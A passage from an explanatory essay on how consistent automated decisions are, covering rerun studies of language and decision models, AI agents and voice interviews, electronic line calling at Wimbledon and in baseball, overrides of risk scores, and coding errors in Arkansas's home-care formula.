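If the city decided 100,000 applications and then ran them all again, about 5,800 decisions would change. That is nearly twice the 3,000 one might expect from the 3%, because the unusual answer can come from either run.

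This calculation assumes that every case is equally likely to change on a rerun. Suppose instead that 94% of cases never change and the other 6% are equally likely to get either of two answers. The model still gives its usual answer 97% of the time on average, but only half of that 6%, or 3,000 decisions, change on a rerun. These are the two extremes, so with an average of 97%, the number of changed decisions is always between 3,000 and about 5,800.

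Several studies from the second half of 2026 measured repeatability on realistic tasks. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a language model marked exam scripts by answering 28 yes-or-no questions about each. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide from titles and abstracts which papers to keep for a research review. Two other studies tested decision models, a recent kind of AI that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) compared 13 models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined how a decision model called Jev judged answers against a list of criteria.

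| Task | System | Runs | Same decision every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail 435 exam scripts | Language model | 4 | 94.7% |
| Keep or exclude 1,131 papers | Language model | 2 | 91.7% |
| Answer 1,273 medical questions | 13 decision models | 3 | 92.3% to 100% |
| Judge answers against criteria | One decision model | 5 | 97.1% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since more runs give a decision more chances to change. Still, the paper screening had the lowest agreement despite having the fewest runs, perhaps because it relied on a loose judgment about relevance, whereas the exam marking broke each script into small questions. Four of the decision models gave identical answers throughout the medical test, so a buyer can find AI that is as repeatable as a fixed rule.

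The changes were mostly in borderline cases. The 23 exam scripts with mixed results averaged 19.88 points out of 40, and the pass mark was 20. An average near 20 is partly to be expected, because a script can only get mixed results if its scores fall on both sides of the pass mark. The evidence from Jev is clearer, because the model's average probability was between 40% and 60% for every verdict that changed. Real systems are therefore probably closer to the coin-toss version of the example than to the version in which every case is equally likely to change.

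This limits how much it helps to ask the model several times and take the majority answer. If every case had the same 97% rate, a majority of three would cut the changed decisions from about 5,800 to about 530, at three times the price. But where the model is equally likely to give either answer, the majority is too, no matter how many votes the city takes. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared pairs of 50-answer votes by an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, on hard science questions. Even where one vote was almost unanimous, the other had a different winner 17% of the time. The two votes were not exact repeats, so chance may not explain all of this.

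### New wording and new versions

A system that gives the same answer to repeated requests can still change its answer when the same case is presented differently. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) asked 14 decision models which of two answers was better. Five of the services returned the same verdict 96 to 100% of the time when sent the same 50 requests again. But swapping the order of the two answers changed 7.7 to 12.9% of verdicts for the strongest models and 38.6% for a small one. A buyer who tested only repeated requests would have missed most of this inconsistency.

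Rabanser and colleagues found something similar with AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. They rephrased each instruction in five ways. Some models handled the rephrasing much worse than others, though most handled broken tools and changed data formats well.

Updates are harder to study because users may not know that one has happened. Suppliers often let customers request the "latest" version of a model under a fixed name, and the version behind that name can change without notice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used such a name for Jev and did not record the version in its main runs. A separate test on the same day identified it as version 1.13.0. Subramanian's study, published two months later, used version 1.14.

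An update can make a model more accurate and still change many of its decisions. Suppose the old version is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and the new one on 92%. Only 2% of decisions change if the new version makes no new mistakes, but 18% change if it fixes every old mistake and gets wrong 8% of cases that the old version got right. The supplier could accurately report a two-point improvement in both situations, so an organization can't tell from that figure how many decisions changed.

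### Agents that succeed once and then fail

Agents have more opportunities to vary because a small difference at one step can change the steps that follow. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models on 165 general assignments, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer-service requests. They ran each task five times, using temperature 0 where they could. Agents often solved a task on one run and failed it on another. Consistency had improved little over two years of new models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models find more ways to tackle a task. The sample of customer-service requests was small, and the newest model came out in mid-2026, so current agents may do better.

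An average success rate can hide inconsistency. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which studies agents that operate ordinary computer programs, therefore measures the share of tasks that an agent completes on every run. Two agents can both succeed 90% of the time and still score differently on this measure. If the first always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, it completes 90% of tasks in all five of five runs. If the second has a 10% chance of failing any task on each run, it completes only 0.9⁵ = 59% of tasks in all five. The first agent is much easier to oversee, because staff can find out which tasks it fails and do those themselves.

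### AI-led job interviews

An organization can also use AI to make the information behind a decision more uniform and leave the decision to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this in a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other firms. PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, 67,056 of these were eligible and went at random to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The main results compare applications that went directly to a human with those that went directly to the AI, 53,660 in total.

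The voice agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could adapt its follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardized test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test result and decided whether to make an offer.

In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received offers, compared with 8.70% in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), reports that the workers hired were no less productive.

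The AI interviews were more uniform than the recruiters' interviews, but far from identical. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a commentary on the experiment, reports that the voice agent covered an average of 45% of the topics in the guide, compared with 38% for the recruiters. The agent also covered topics in a more regular order, with a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.33 for the recruiters. The agent had technical difficulties in 7% of cases, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI.

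Jabarian and Henkel suggest that the AI helped by removing noise from the information that recruiters received. This is plausible, but the experiment also changed who judged the interview. Recruiters in the human group reviewed only interviews that they had conducted themselves, while in the AI group they judged a conversation they had taken no part in. They gave the AI interviews fewer low scores and more medium ones, and relied more on the language test when making offers. Part of the increase in offers could therefore come from a change in how recruiters judged. Simple leniency is an unlikely explanation, since it would tend to produce worse hires, and among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month. (Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.)

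Recruiters still reviewed every case, and eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that they took about twice as long to review AI-led interviews. The experiment required this review, so it doesn't show what the company would have done on its own, only that an organization can standardize one stage and keep human judgment at the next. It also can't show how repeatable the voice agent is, because no applicant had two interviews under the same conditions.

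### When buyers expect too much repeatability

Buyers can easily overestimate how repeatable their systems are, though how many do is unknown. In normal use a system decides each case once, so nobody sees the other answer it might have given. A manager who watches only the success rate can also miss the inconsistency, because the rate can stay almost the same while individual answers change. In the study by Figalová and colleagues, both runs of GPT-5.4 found about 82 to 83% of the papers known to belong in the review. Yet the runs disagreed on 94 papers, including 29 relevant ones that one run kept and the other rejected.

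This kind of variation also favors people who reapply. If the bus driver's application has an independent 1 in 2 chance of approval each time, submitting it three times raises the chance of at least one approval to 7 in 8. Grants now depend on whether people try again, although the city bought the program so that they would no longer depend on which caseworker opened the file.

Running the same cases again can expose some of a language model's errors, because the answers may differ. This qualifies the claim that a consistent system's errors do not show up as disagreement. The city could run every application twice and send caseworkers only those with two different answers, which would be between 3,000 and 5,800 of the 100,000 in the earlier example. A buyer who thinks the answers never vary has no reason to do this and loses an easy way to find doubtful cases.

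Rerunning a model can't reveal mistakes that it makes every time. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested three language models on selecting genes that met a statistical threshold. Repeated runs produced almost identical selections, even in some cases where the selection had no genes in common with the correct one.

Exact repeatability doesn't settle the borderline cases either. A deterministic mode would give the bus driver the same answer every time, but slightly different wording in the application might still have produced the opposite answer. The case would be as doubtful as before, but rerunning it would no longer reveal the doubt, so the city would also have to vary the wording to find such cases.

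Buyers can test for all this before they rely on a system. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing with repeated runs and equivalent inputs, scoring each property separately, and setting minimum scores before testing begins. An organization that sets the minimums afterwards may be tempted to accept whatever the system scored. The results apply only to the version tested, so the buyer needs to know when the supplier changes the model and run the tests again.

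## Precision: electronic officiating in tennis and baseball

A line call in tennis depends on where the ball landed, so cameras can settle it by measurement, regardless of how anyone describes the case. Wimbledon and Major League Baseball both use a ball-tracking system called Hawk-Eye to make calls more accurate, but they set up review in opposite ways.

| Competition | Who makes the call | Who can correct it |
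|---|---|---|
| Wimbledon, 2007–2024 | Line judge | Chair umpire, or Hawk-Eye if a player challenges |
| Wimbledon, since 2025 | Hawk-Eye | Chair umpire, but only if the system has plainly failed |
| Major League Baseball, since 2026 | Home-plate umpire | Hawk-Eye, if a player challenges |

### How cameras produce a call

A single camera image shows only the ball's direction from that camera. Lines drawn from two or more cameras cross at a single point, which gives the ball's position in space. The software repeats this many times a second to trace the ball's path, works out where it touched the ground and compares that spot with a stored map of the court. It also has to apply the right lines, because a serve must land in the service box while later shots can land anywhere in the court. An automated voice then announces "fault" for a bad serve or "out" for a bad shot, and makes no announcement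 if the ball is in.

When players could still challenge calls, Hawk-Eye's maker gave its average error in tennis as 3.6 millimeters. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, a system with that average error would miss about a third of balls that land 2 millimeters out and about one in 75 that land 10 millimeters out. Wimbledon now uses an "enhanced" version, according to BBC Sport's *Wimbledon announces change after line call controversy* (2025). Its error may be smaller, which would narrow the band of borderline cases around the line but not eliminate it.

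Baseball's cameras measure whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, the area over home plate where a batter is expected to hit the ball. A pitch that the batter doesn't swing at is a strike if it passes through the zone and a ball if it doesn't. The zone for the league's Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) is 17 inches wide and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the player's height, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* (2026). For a six-foot batter, that is 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground.

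The automated ball-strike system (ABS) checks the ball's position over the middle of the plate. If a curveball is high enough at the front edge but too low by the middle, ABS calls it a ball. The league could have chosen the front edge instead with no loss of camera precision, and better cameras can't determine which definition is right.

### Wimbledon removes its line judges

The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, announced in October 2024 that electronic line calling would replace line judges on every match court. Its chief executive, Sally Bolton, said the club was "seeking maximum accuracy in our officiating", according to the ATP Tour's *Wimbledon embraces live electronic line calling* (2024). She added that players would get the same conditions as at a number of other tournaments, which is an argument for consistency.

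The club also ended the challenges that players had been able to make since 2007. This removed little human review, because a challenge had always been an appeal from a line judge to Hawk-Eye. Once Hawk-Eye made the first call, a challenge would only have produced the same system's result again. Players can still request a replay "for review purposes only", according to Wimbledon's *Officials cover more than 760 matches during The Championships*, but BBC Sport explains that the replay on the big screen is essentially a picture of the call the system has already made.

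Losing the line judges mattered more, because whenever a player challenged a call, a person and a machine had judged the same ball separately, and a large gap between their judgments could reveal a fault in either. Since 2025, the only official view besides the machine's has come from the chair umpire, who sits at the net and has other things to watch.

### The game without tracking

On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia played Sonay Kartal of Britain in the fourth round at Wimbledon, on Centre Court. During the game at 4–4 in the first set, the tracking was off on part of the server's side of the court, and nobody told the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth. The club later explained in a statement that the system's operators had switched it off by mistake (quoted in McCaffrey, 2025, *Wimbledon issue apology after astonishing electronic fault*).

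The system missed three calls in that game. Helwerth made the first two calls himself. With Pavlyuchenkova one point from winning the game, Kartal hit a backhand well past the baseline and there was no call. Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing. Helwerth halted the match, consulted the review official and had the players replay the point. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, although Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

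Helwerth could have called the third ball out as well. Bolton assumed that Helwerth had not seen it properly, but Pavlyuchenkova said the umpire admitted after the match to seeing it out. According to Fendrich (2025), in *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*, the review official and the Hawk-Eye official should have warned Helwerth that the system was down.

Inattention, which experiments have tested for in people monitoring dependable machines, doesn't explain much here, since Helwerth caught two of the three balls without knowing that the tracking was off. His calls may have helped to hide the failure, because the players got the right call both times and the match went on. Still, an umpire who has to make line calls on a fully automated court has good evidence that something is wrong. Satish reports in *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal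 for line-call error* that even after the match, the club first said the system had been off only for the disputed point. It took an investigation to establish that it had been off for the whole game.

Bolton said that the technology had worked "optimally" and that the human part of the operation had failed. The club also expressed full confidence in the accuracy of its ball tracking. Both statements could be true, but accuracy describes only the calls the system makes. Players also need the system to be on, and Bolton acknowledged that this depends on people.

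The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off the tracking manually, and said the error could not happen again. The change addresses that particular mistake, but it doesn't by itself ensure that an umpire will know when the tracking stops for another reason. It also leaves operators with one less way to intervene if the tracking malfunctions.

### Wrong calls and missing calls

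The system failed differently a few days later, in a men's quarter-final between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov. Fritz hit a forehand well inside the baseline, and the automated voice called "fault" in the middle of the rally. According to the club's statement in BBC Sport's *Point replayed in Fritz match after line call 'malfunction'*, the server had begun the service motion while a ball boy or girl was still crossing the net, so the system didn't register that the point had started. It then tracked Fritz's forehand as if it were a serve and applied the wrong lines, though the cameras may have located the ball to the millimeter.

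Everybody on court noticed this wrong call immediately because "fault" makes no sense during a rally, and the umpire stopped play and ordered a replay of the point. The failure in Pavlyuchenkova's match was a missing call, which is harder to notice because silence normally means that the ball was in. A system that has been switched off is also silent, so people can detect the failure only if they know independently that there should have been a call.

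The same problem can arise wherever a system reports only exceptions. If a bank's fraud detector wrongly blocks a customer's card, the customer will soon call, but if the detector stops working, the lack of alerts may just look like a week with little fraud.

One remedy is to make the system confirm that it is working. For example, a light beside the umpire could flash for every bounce the cameras track, including balls that are in, so a bounce without a flash would show that something had gone wrong. In 2026 Wimbledon added "out" and "fault" signals to its scoreboards, after complaints that some people couldn't hear the calls or missed having the line judges' hand signals. These signals help people who don't hear a call, but they appear only when the system makes one, so a blank scoreboard could mean either that the ball was in or that the system had failed.

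A complete shutdown is much easier to spot. Herman reported for Reuters that a problem with the line-calling system stopped play on every court at Wimbledon's qualifying tournament on 24 June 2026. Putney News' *Lights out at Roehampton* attributes the problem to a power cut in temperatures above 34°C and says the stoppage lasted almost 90 minutes. The delay was inconvenient but safer than playing on without tracking and treating every silence as "in".

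Wimbledon also introduced video review in 2026, on six courts and with no limit on requests, as Associated Press' *Wimbledon introduces video review on six courts for this year's tournament* (2026) reports. Players can use it to contest the chair umpire's judgments, such as whether a ball bounced twice or touched a player. They can't use it to contest electronic line calls, according to Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026). The club therefore added a check on its human officials but not on the electronic system, a year after television pictures of a match showed that the system had missed a call.

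### Baseball lets players appeal to the machine

In Major League Baseball, the umpire behind home plate still calls every pitch that the batter doesn't swing at. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, without help from the manager. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the electronic system upholds the call. A team with none left gets one at the start of each extra inning. Some software outside sport similarly checks the draft decisions of human judges.

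Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 a game, and the system overturned 5,686 calls (54%), according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) shows a similar rate, 53.3%, for the season up to mid-June. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

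In the first three weeks of the season, players challenged only 2.6% of ball and strike calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. They won 54% of those challenges, so the system overturned about 1.4% of all calls. The 54% success rate overstates how often umpires are wrong, because players, like people who appeal home-care decisions, contest the calls that look wrong to them.

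That 1.4% understates the umpires' error rate, because nobody challenged the other 97.4% of calls, and some of those were wrong too. In 2024, before the league adopted the system, umpires called balls on 10.9% of the pitches in the strike zone that batters didn't swing at, according to Newsday. The early-season figures imply about 158 calls a game. If umpires got 7% of those wrong, they would miss about 11, and challenges would correct only two of them.

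Overturn rates are also a poor way to compare umpires. Suppose one umpire makes 15 mistakes in a game and another makes five. If players challenge four of each umpire's calls and win two, both umpires have an overturn rate of 50%, although the first made three times as many mistakes.

The rate also depends on how willing players are to gamble. Let *G* be what a team gains if it overturns the call, *V* the value of keeping the challenge for later, and *p* the chance that the call is wrong. A challenge is worth making when

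*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *V*, or *p* > *V* / (*G* + *V*)

If keeping a challenge is worth as much as overturning the call, a player should be more than 50% sure the call is wrong before challenging it. If the challenge is worth only a quarter as much, 20% is enough. A spare challenge loses nearly all its value by the end of the ninth inning, so players should challenge with less certainty late in the game.

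Baseball Reference's figures to mid-June fit the formula well. Teams that still had both challenges won 60% of their challenges in the first inning but only 36% in the ninth. The success rate was also 59% on the first pitch to a batter and 38% with three balls and two strikes, when the next call ends the batter's turn. Umpires probably don't improve that much over nine innings or a few pitches. The formula doesn't explain everything, though. Teams challenged more often in the playoffs, which should have lowered their success rate, but batters won a larger share of their challenges than before, according to the Associated Press's *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

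Challenges make calls more accurate, but teams don't benefit equally. Over the season, the Cincinnati Reds gained an estimated net 16.8 runs from overturned calls, including those from opponents' challenges, while Cleveland lost 13.4. A team can get a mistaken call corrected only if its players spot the mistake and still have a challenge. Wimbledon's system is more consistent in this respect because it uses cameras to call every ball, whether or not a player complains.

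Baseball has no direct check on the machine, whose ruling is final. An "overturned" call means only that the umpire disagreed with the cameras and the league sided with the cameras. But because umpires still call every pitch, the league can compare their calls with the cameras' on hundreds of thousands of pitches a year. If the cameras in one ballpark shifted by an inch, umpires there would suddenly appear to make many more mistakes, and somebody could investigate. This safeguard may weaken as umpires learn to call the machine's strike zone, just as Allstate's settlements stopped being an independent reference once adjusters followed Colossus.

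### The role of cost

Baseball kept its umpires, so it can't have adopted the system to save their wages. It already used Hawk-Eye for pitch and player statistics, so the extra expense may have been modest. The system is officially "powered by T-Mobile", which suggests a sponsor covers part of the bill.

Wimbledon's motive is harder to establish because the club no longer has to pay line judges. It still has to pay for the technology, including a control room where 50 operators watch 144 screens, so its total spending could be higher or lower than before. Bolton spoke of accuracy and of matching other tournaments, and the club's chair, Debbie Jevans, said "the players wanted it". Neither mentioned savings in those remarks, but savings could still have been a motive. Video review is slight evidence that the club cares about quality, since it presumably costs money and replaces nobody.

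Wimbledon removed people from line calling, while baseball kept its umpires. If both organizations mainly wanted accurate calls, that goal alone doesn't determine how much human review remains. Baseball may have kept its umpires partly out of tradition, and two cases are too few to show which choice is more common.

### Why failures are easy to see in sport

Kartal's backhand landed in front of a full crowd, and within seconds television replays let viewers check independently where it fell. Pavlyuchenkova knew at once that the missing call had hurt her, and she had every reason to complain. In tennis and baseball, any mistake harms one side, and that side is present and usually watching the ball. An older Australian who gets too little home care has no such replay, because the right amount of help isn't a physical fact that a crowd can see.

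Even in sport, people can reliably spot only large errors. If the cameras on one court placed every ball 5 millimeters too far from the center, the system would be consistent but would call some good balls out, and neither the crowd nor the umpire could reliably see so small a difference. Players might suspect an error but be unable to prove it. At Wimbledon in 2025, Emma Raducanu and Jack Draper questioned the system's accuracy, and Belinda Bencic said players were discussing it in the locker room. Tim Henman, a former British number one, dismissed such complaints, telling BBC Sport that "100 times out of 100" a look back at the ball proves the player wrong and the technology right.

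If Henman meant the official replay, it can't test Hawk-Eye's accuracy because it comes from the same tracking system. The complaints aren't proof either, since players are poor judges of a fast ball that lands close to a line. The club could settle the question by pointing a separate high-speed camera at a stretch of line, collecting a few hundred close calls, and comparing the pictures with Hawk-Eye's decisions.

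## Equal treatment: the case for removing human discretion

A high-speed camera can check a line call at Wimbledon, but no comparable measurement shows how much home care a person should get or what the right bail decision is. Organizations that hand such decisions to a rule or a score often defend the change as fairer. Their argument for less case review has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Like cases should get like treatment.
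2. People who judge cases one at a time treat like cases very differently.
3. People who can override a good score usually make its decisions worse.
4. So organizations should narrow people's discretion, including their power to change individual results.

Someone who accepts all four steps should probably still want regular sample audits, because the third premise applies only to a good score.

### Unequal judges

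Even people who fight allocation formulas in court tend to accept that assessments should be objective. Nicholas Bessey, who has disabilities and is suing Nebraska over its new assessment system, has asked the court to require an "objective assessment process", according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*.

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who co-wrote *Noise*, has argued both for and against rules. *Problems with Rules* (1995) grants that rules promote equal treatment, but warns that they cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should, that circumstances outrun them, and that they can drive discretion underground. The insurance adjusters who learned which answers made Colossus produce the figure they wanted are a good example of the last problem. *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) is more favorable. Sunstein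 argues there that algorithms eliminate noise, which prevents unequal treatment and also reduces errors, though they can perpetuate discrimination if their data reflect it. (Language models are often an exception.)

*Noise* supports the second premise with a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the defendants in the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges unanimously agreed to impose prison in only three cases. In one case, the average prison term was 1.1 years and the longest was 15 years. Across the cases, the average sentence was about 7 years, and the standard deviation between judges was about 3.4 years.

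Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein split this variation into two parts. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher overall than others. Pattern noise arises because judges differ over which cases deserve harshness, so one may be severe on fraud and mild on robbery while a colleague does the reverse. Each part had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years, and because they combine as squares (2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4²), the total was about 3.4 years. A court could keep discretion and tell its harshest and mildest judges how far they are from the average. Even if that removed all the level noise, the standard deviation would fall only from 3.4 years to 2.4.

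The judges all read the same short descriptions and never met a defendant, so the study measures how much they disagree when they have the same information. It does not test the best reason for discretion, which is that a judge who meets the defendant may notice something important.

### Managers and judges who overrule a score

Real overrides are a better test, because the people making them do have extra information. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whom they liked. Workers in these jobs often leave quickly, so Hoffman and colleagues judged hires by how long they stayed. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those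 hired without it.

Managers sometimes hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available. When managers had similar applicants to choose from, the ones who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner. If they had made the exceptions because they knew something the test missed, their hires should have been at least as good as other managers' hires. Where the economists had data on output, they found no sign that managers were accepting earlier departures in exchange for more productive workers. These results are averages, so some of the exceptions may have been excellent decisions.

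Bail is harder to study because when a judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang addressed this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, so the people whom lenient judges release provide evidence about how the people whom strict judges jail would have behaved if released.

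Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. The study offers suggestive evidence that these more successful judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to highly salient events.

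A ban on overrides would therefore improve the decisions of nine in ten judges and worsen those of the tenth. A court could let only the best judges override, but it would need outcome data to identify them. Two similar defendants might also get different decisions because only one came before a trusted judge. Someone who cares mainly about accuracy should accept this inequality, but someone who cares mainly about equal treatment may not.

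### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a tool that was partly broken, unlike the working tools that Hoffman's and Angelova's teams studied. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A program shows them a risk score based on the family's administrative records. For a time, a glitch fed some wrong inputs into the program, so it showed wrong scores for some families. The researchers later calculated what those scores should have been.

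Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to go against it. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they had other grounds for judging the risk. The result shows that experienced staff can resist a faulty score without being told that something has broken. It doesn't show that the screeners caught every wrong score, or that the children were safer as a result.

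These findings are compatible with the studies of managers and bail judges. People can be bad at improving a sound score and still be useful when the score is badly wrong. An organization that forbids overrides gets better decisions while its system works, but it loses a way to notice and limit the damage when the system fails.

### When an override adds information

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a classic example of a justified override. A formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, because the injury is decisive, easy to verify and too rare for the formula to include. The danger is that people believe they have found such exceptions too often. A manager who likes an applicant's handshake may feel just as sure that a hiring formula should be ignored.

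An override adds information when the reviewer knows a relevant fact the system left out, or can see that a fact it used is wrong. If the reviewer has the same facts and only weighs them differently, an override mostly adds noise, unless the system's weights are bad.

Some algebra shows how much room a reviewer should have. Let *u* be the number of hours that a formula wrongly leaves out of a person's award, with a negative *u* for an award that is too high. A nurse visits and proposes a correction of *u* + *e*, where *e* is the nurse's own error and has nothing to do with *u*. If the agency applies only a fraction *w* of the correction, the remaining error is *we* − (1 − *w*)*u*. When the nurse's errors average zero, the mean squared error is

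(1 − *w*)²*U*² + *w*²*E*²

where *U*² and *E*² are the averages of *u*² and *e*². The best fraction is *w* = *U*² / (*U*² + *E*²).

Suppose the formula is right on average, with *U* = 5 hours a week, and the nurse is twice as unreliable, with *E* = 10. The best fraction is then one fifth. Now suppose a coding mistake also takes 11 hours a week from everyone with a certain diagnosis. For those people, the average of *u*² rises from 25 to 25 + 11² = 146.

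| What the agency does with the nurse's correction | Mean squared error, formula working | Mean squared error, coding mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 25 | 146 |
| Applies a fifth of it | 20 | 97 |
| Applies all of it | 100 | 100 |

If the agency must either ignore the nurse or always follow the nurse, it should ignore the nurse as long as the formula works. This is a simple version of the case against discretion. But a little discretion is better than none, even when the nurse is much less reliable than the formula, because the nurse knows something the formula doesn't. With the coding mistake, the best fraction rises to about 0.6, but an agency that doesn't know about the mistake has no reason to raise the fraction.

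### Arkansas stops letting nurses set the hours

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. For years Arkansas paid for 56 hours of help a week in her home, the most her program allowed. In 2016 an assessor asked her the usual questions, typed the answers into a computer and told her she would now get 32 hours, though her condition hadn't improved. Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, reports that, by Dobbs's account, neither she nor the assessor seemed to understand what had happened.

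Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes that the federal government and the states jointly fund, pays for Arkansas's home-care program, ARChoices. In 2018 the program had about 8,800 members, all with disabilities severe enough to qualify them for a nursing home. *ARChoices*, a fact sheet from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which later sued the state, describes how the state's way of setting care hours changed. Until 2013 a state nurse visited, asked about 30 questions and set the hours. From 2013 the nurse asked more than 280 questions but still set the hours. From January 2016 the nurse asked the questions and a formula set the hours.

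The formula, called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, came from InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers. Its main designer was Brant Fries, a professor at the University of Michigan. The formula works like a flowchart, using about 60 of the nurse's answers to sort people into 23 groups. Arkansas chose how many hours each group would get.

State officials defended the formula on grounds of equal treatment, saying the old system was ripe for favoritism and arbitrary decisions. A spokesperson called the new one "much more objective". *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) notes that Craig Cloud, who ran the division responsible, told a local television station that it used "objective standards" and gave "consistent decisions". The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal Medicaid agency approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state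 would start using an objective tool to allocate hours.

The federal agency later firmly opposed discretion. In June 2018, with the formula under challenge in court, the state asked whether it could award hours without it. George Failla, a federal official, replied that the agency had approved no alternative and "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the case, called the state's letter to Failla "very short and slanted" and answered that federal rules didn't require an algorithm and that Arkansas had let nurses use discretion until 2016. Failla's email came more than two years after the switch to the formula, so it can't have caused the switch, but it shows that a state could face pressure from its main funder to remove human judgment.

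### The cuts

A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of ARChoices members, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said a substantial share had gained hours, but Legal Aid says the state provided no data on the size of the gains or losses. The average change for the whole program is therefore unknown.

More is known about the people who sued. Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, bedridden and fed through a tube, went from 46 hours a week to 35. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 to 32, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. In a later state lawsuit, the plaintiffs alleged that their own hours had been cut by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Accounts of the case often mention this figure, but it doesn't describe the program as a whole. Most of the roughly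 100 people who had come to Legal Aid within a year had received at least 40 hours and lost 20 to 60% of them. People with large cuts are more likely to call a lawyer, but the new limits also suggest that those who had received the most hours lost many of them. Nurses could previously award up to 48 hours to older people and 56 to younger ones, while the formula held most people below 40. It allowed up to 81 hours in theory, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for that many.

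The program produced some strange results even when it ran as designed. According to a Legal Aid memorandum that Calo and Citron quote, the program gave a person with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same care as a person with only quadriplegia. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. De Liban told Lecher that pneumonia could move someone into a group with fewer hours of care, though Fries denied this.

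### The errors that came out in court

Jacobs and Ledgerwood sued in federal court in 2016. Ledgerwood won an administrative appeal and left the case, but Jacobs's claim went to trial that autumn. De Liban asked Fries, who was testifying about the formula, to sort Jacobs into a group by hand. Fries's result differed from the one the state's software had produced. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted there had been a mistake and said the state would restore Jacobs's hours.

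Arkansas's software contractor, the Center for Information Management, was using a version of the formula that left out diabetes. Fries later wrote to the state that this had reduced the care of about 19% of all members. Whether the omission was an error is disputed. Fries called the choice between the versions "very, very marginal" and noted that New York used the same one. But Fries's own report described the other version as a slightly better match for Arkansas.

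A second fault was plainly a mistake. The company had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and reduced hours for most of them. Its president called this "an error on our part". Such faults aren't limited to Arkansas. Gules-Guctas examined 71 court dockets in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* and found that errors in turning legal requirements into code led to results that departed from the law.

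The state had not caught either problem itself. Senior officials, including Cloud, testified that they didn't understand the formula and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. According to Calo and Citron, De Liban had worked out much of the formula by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked for help.

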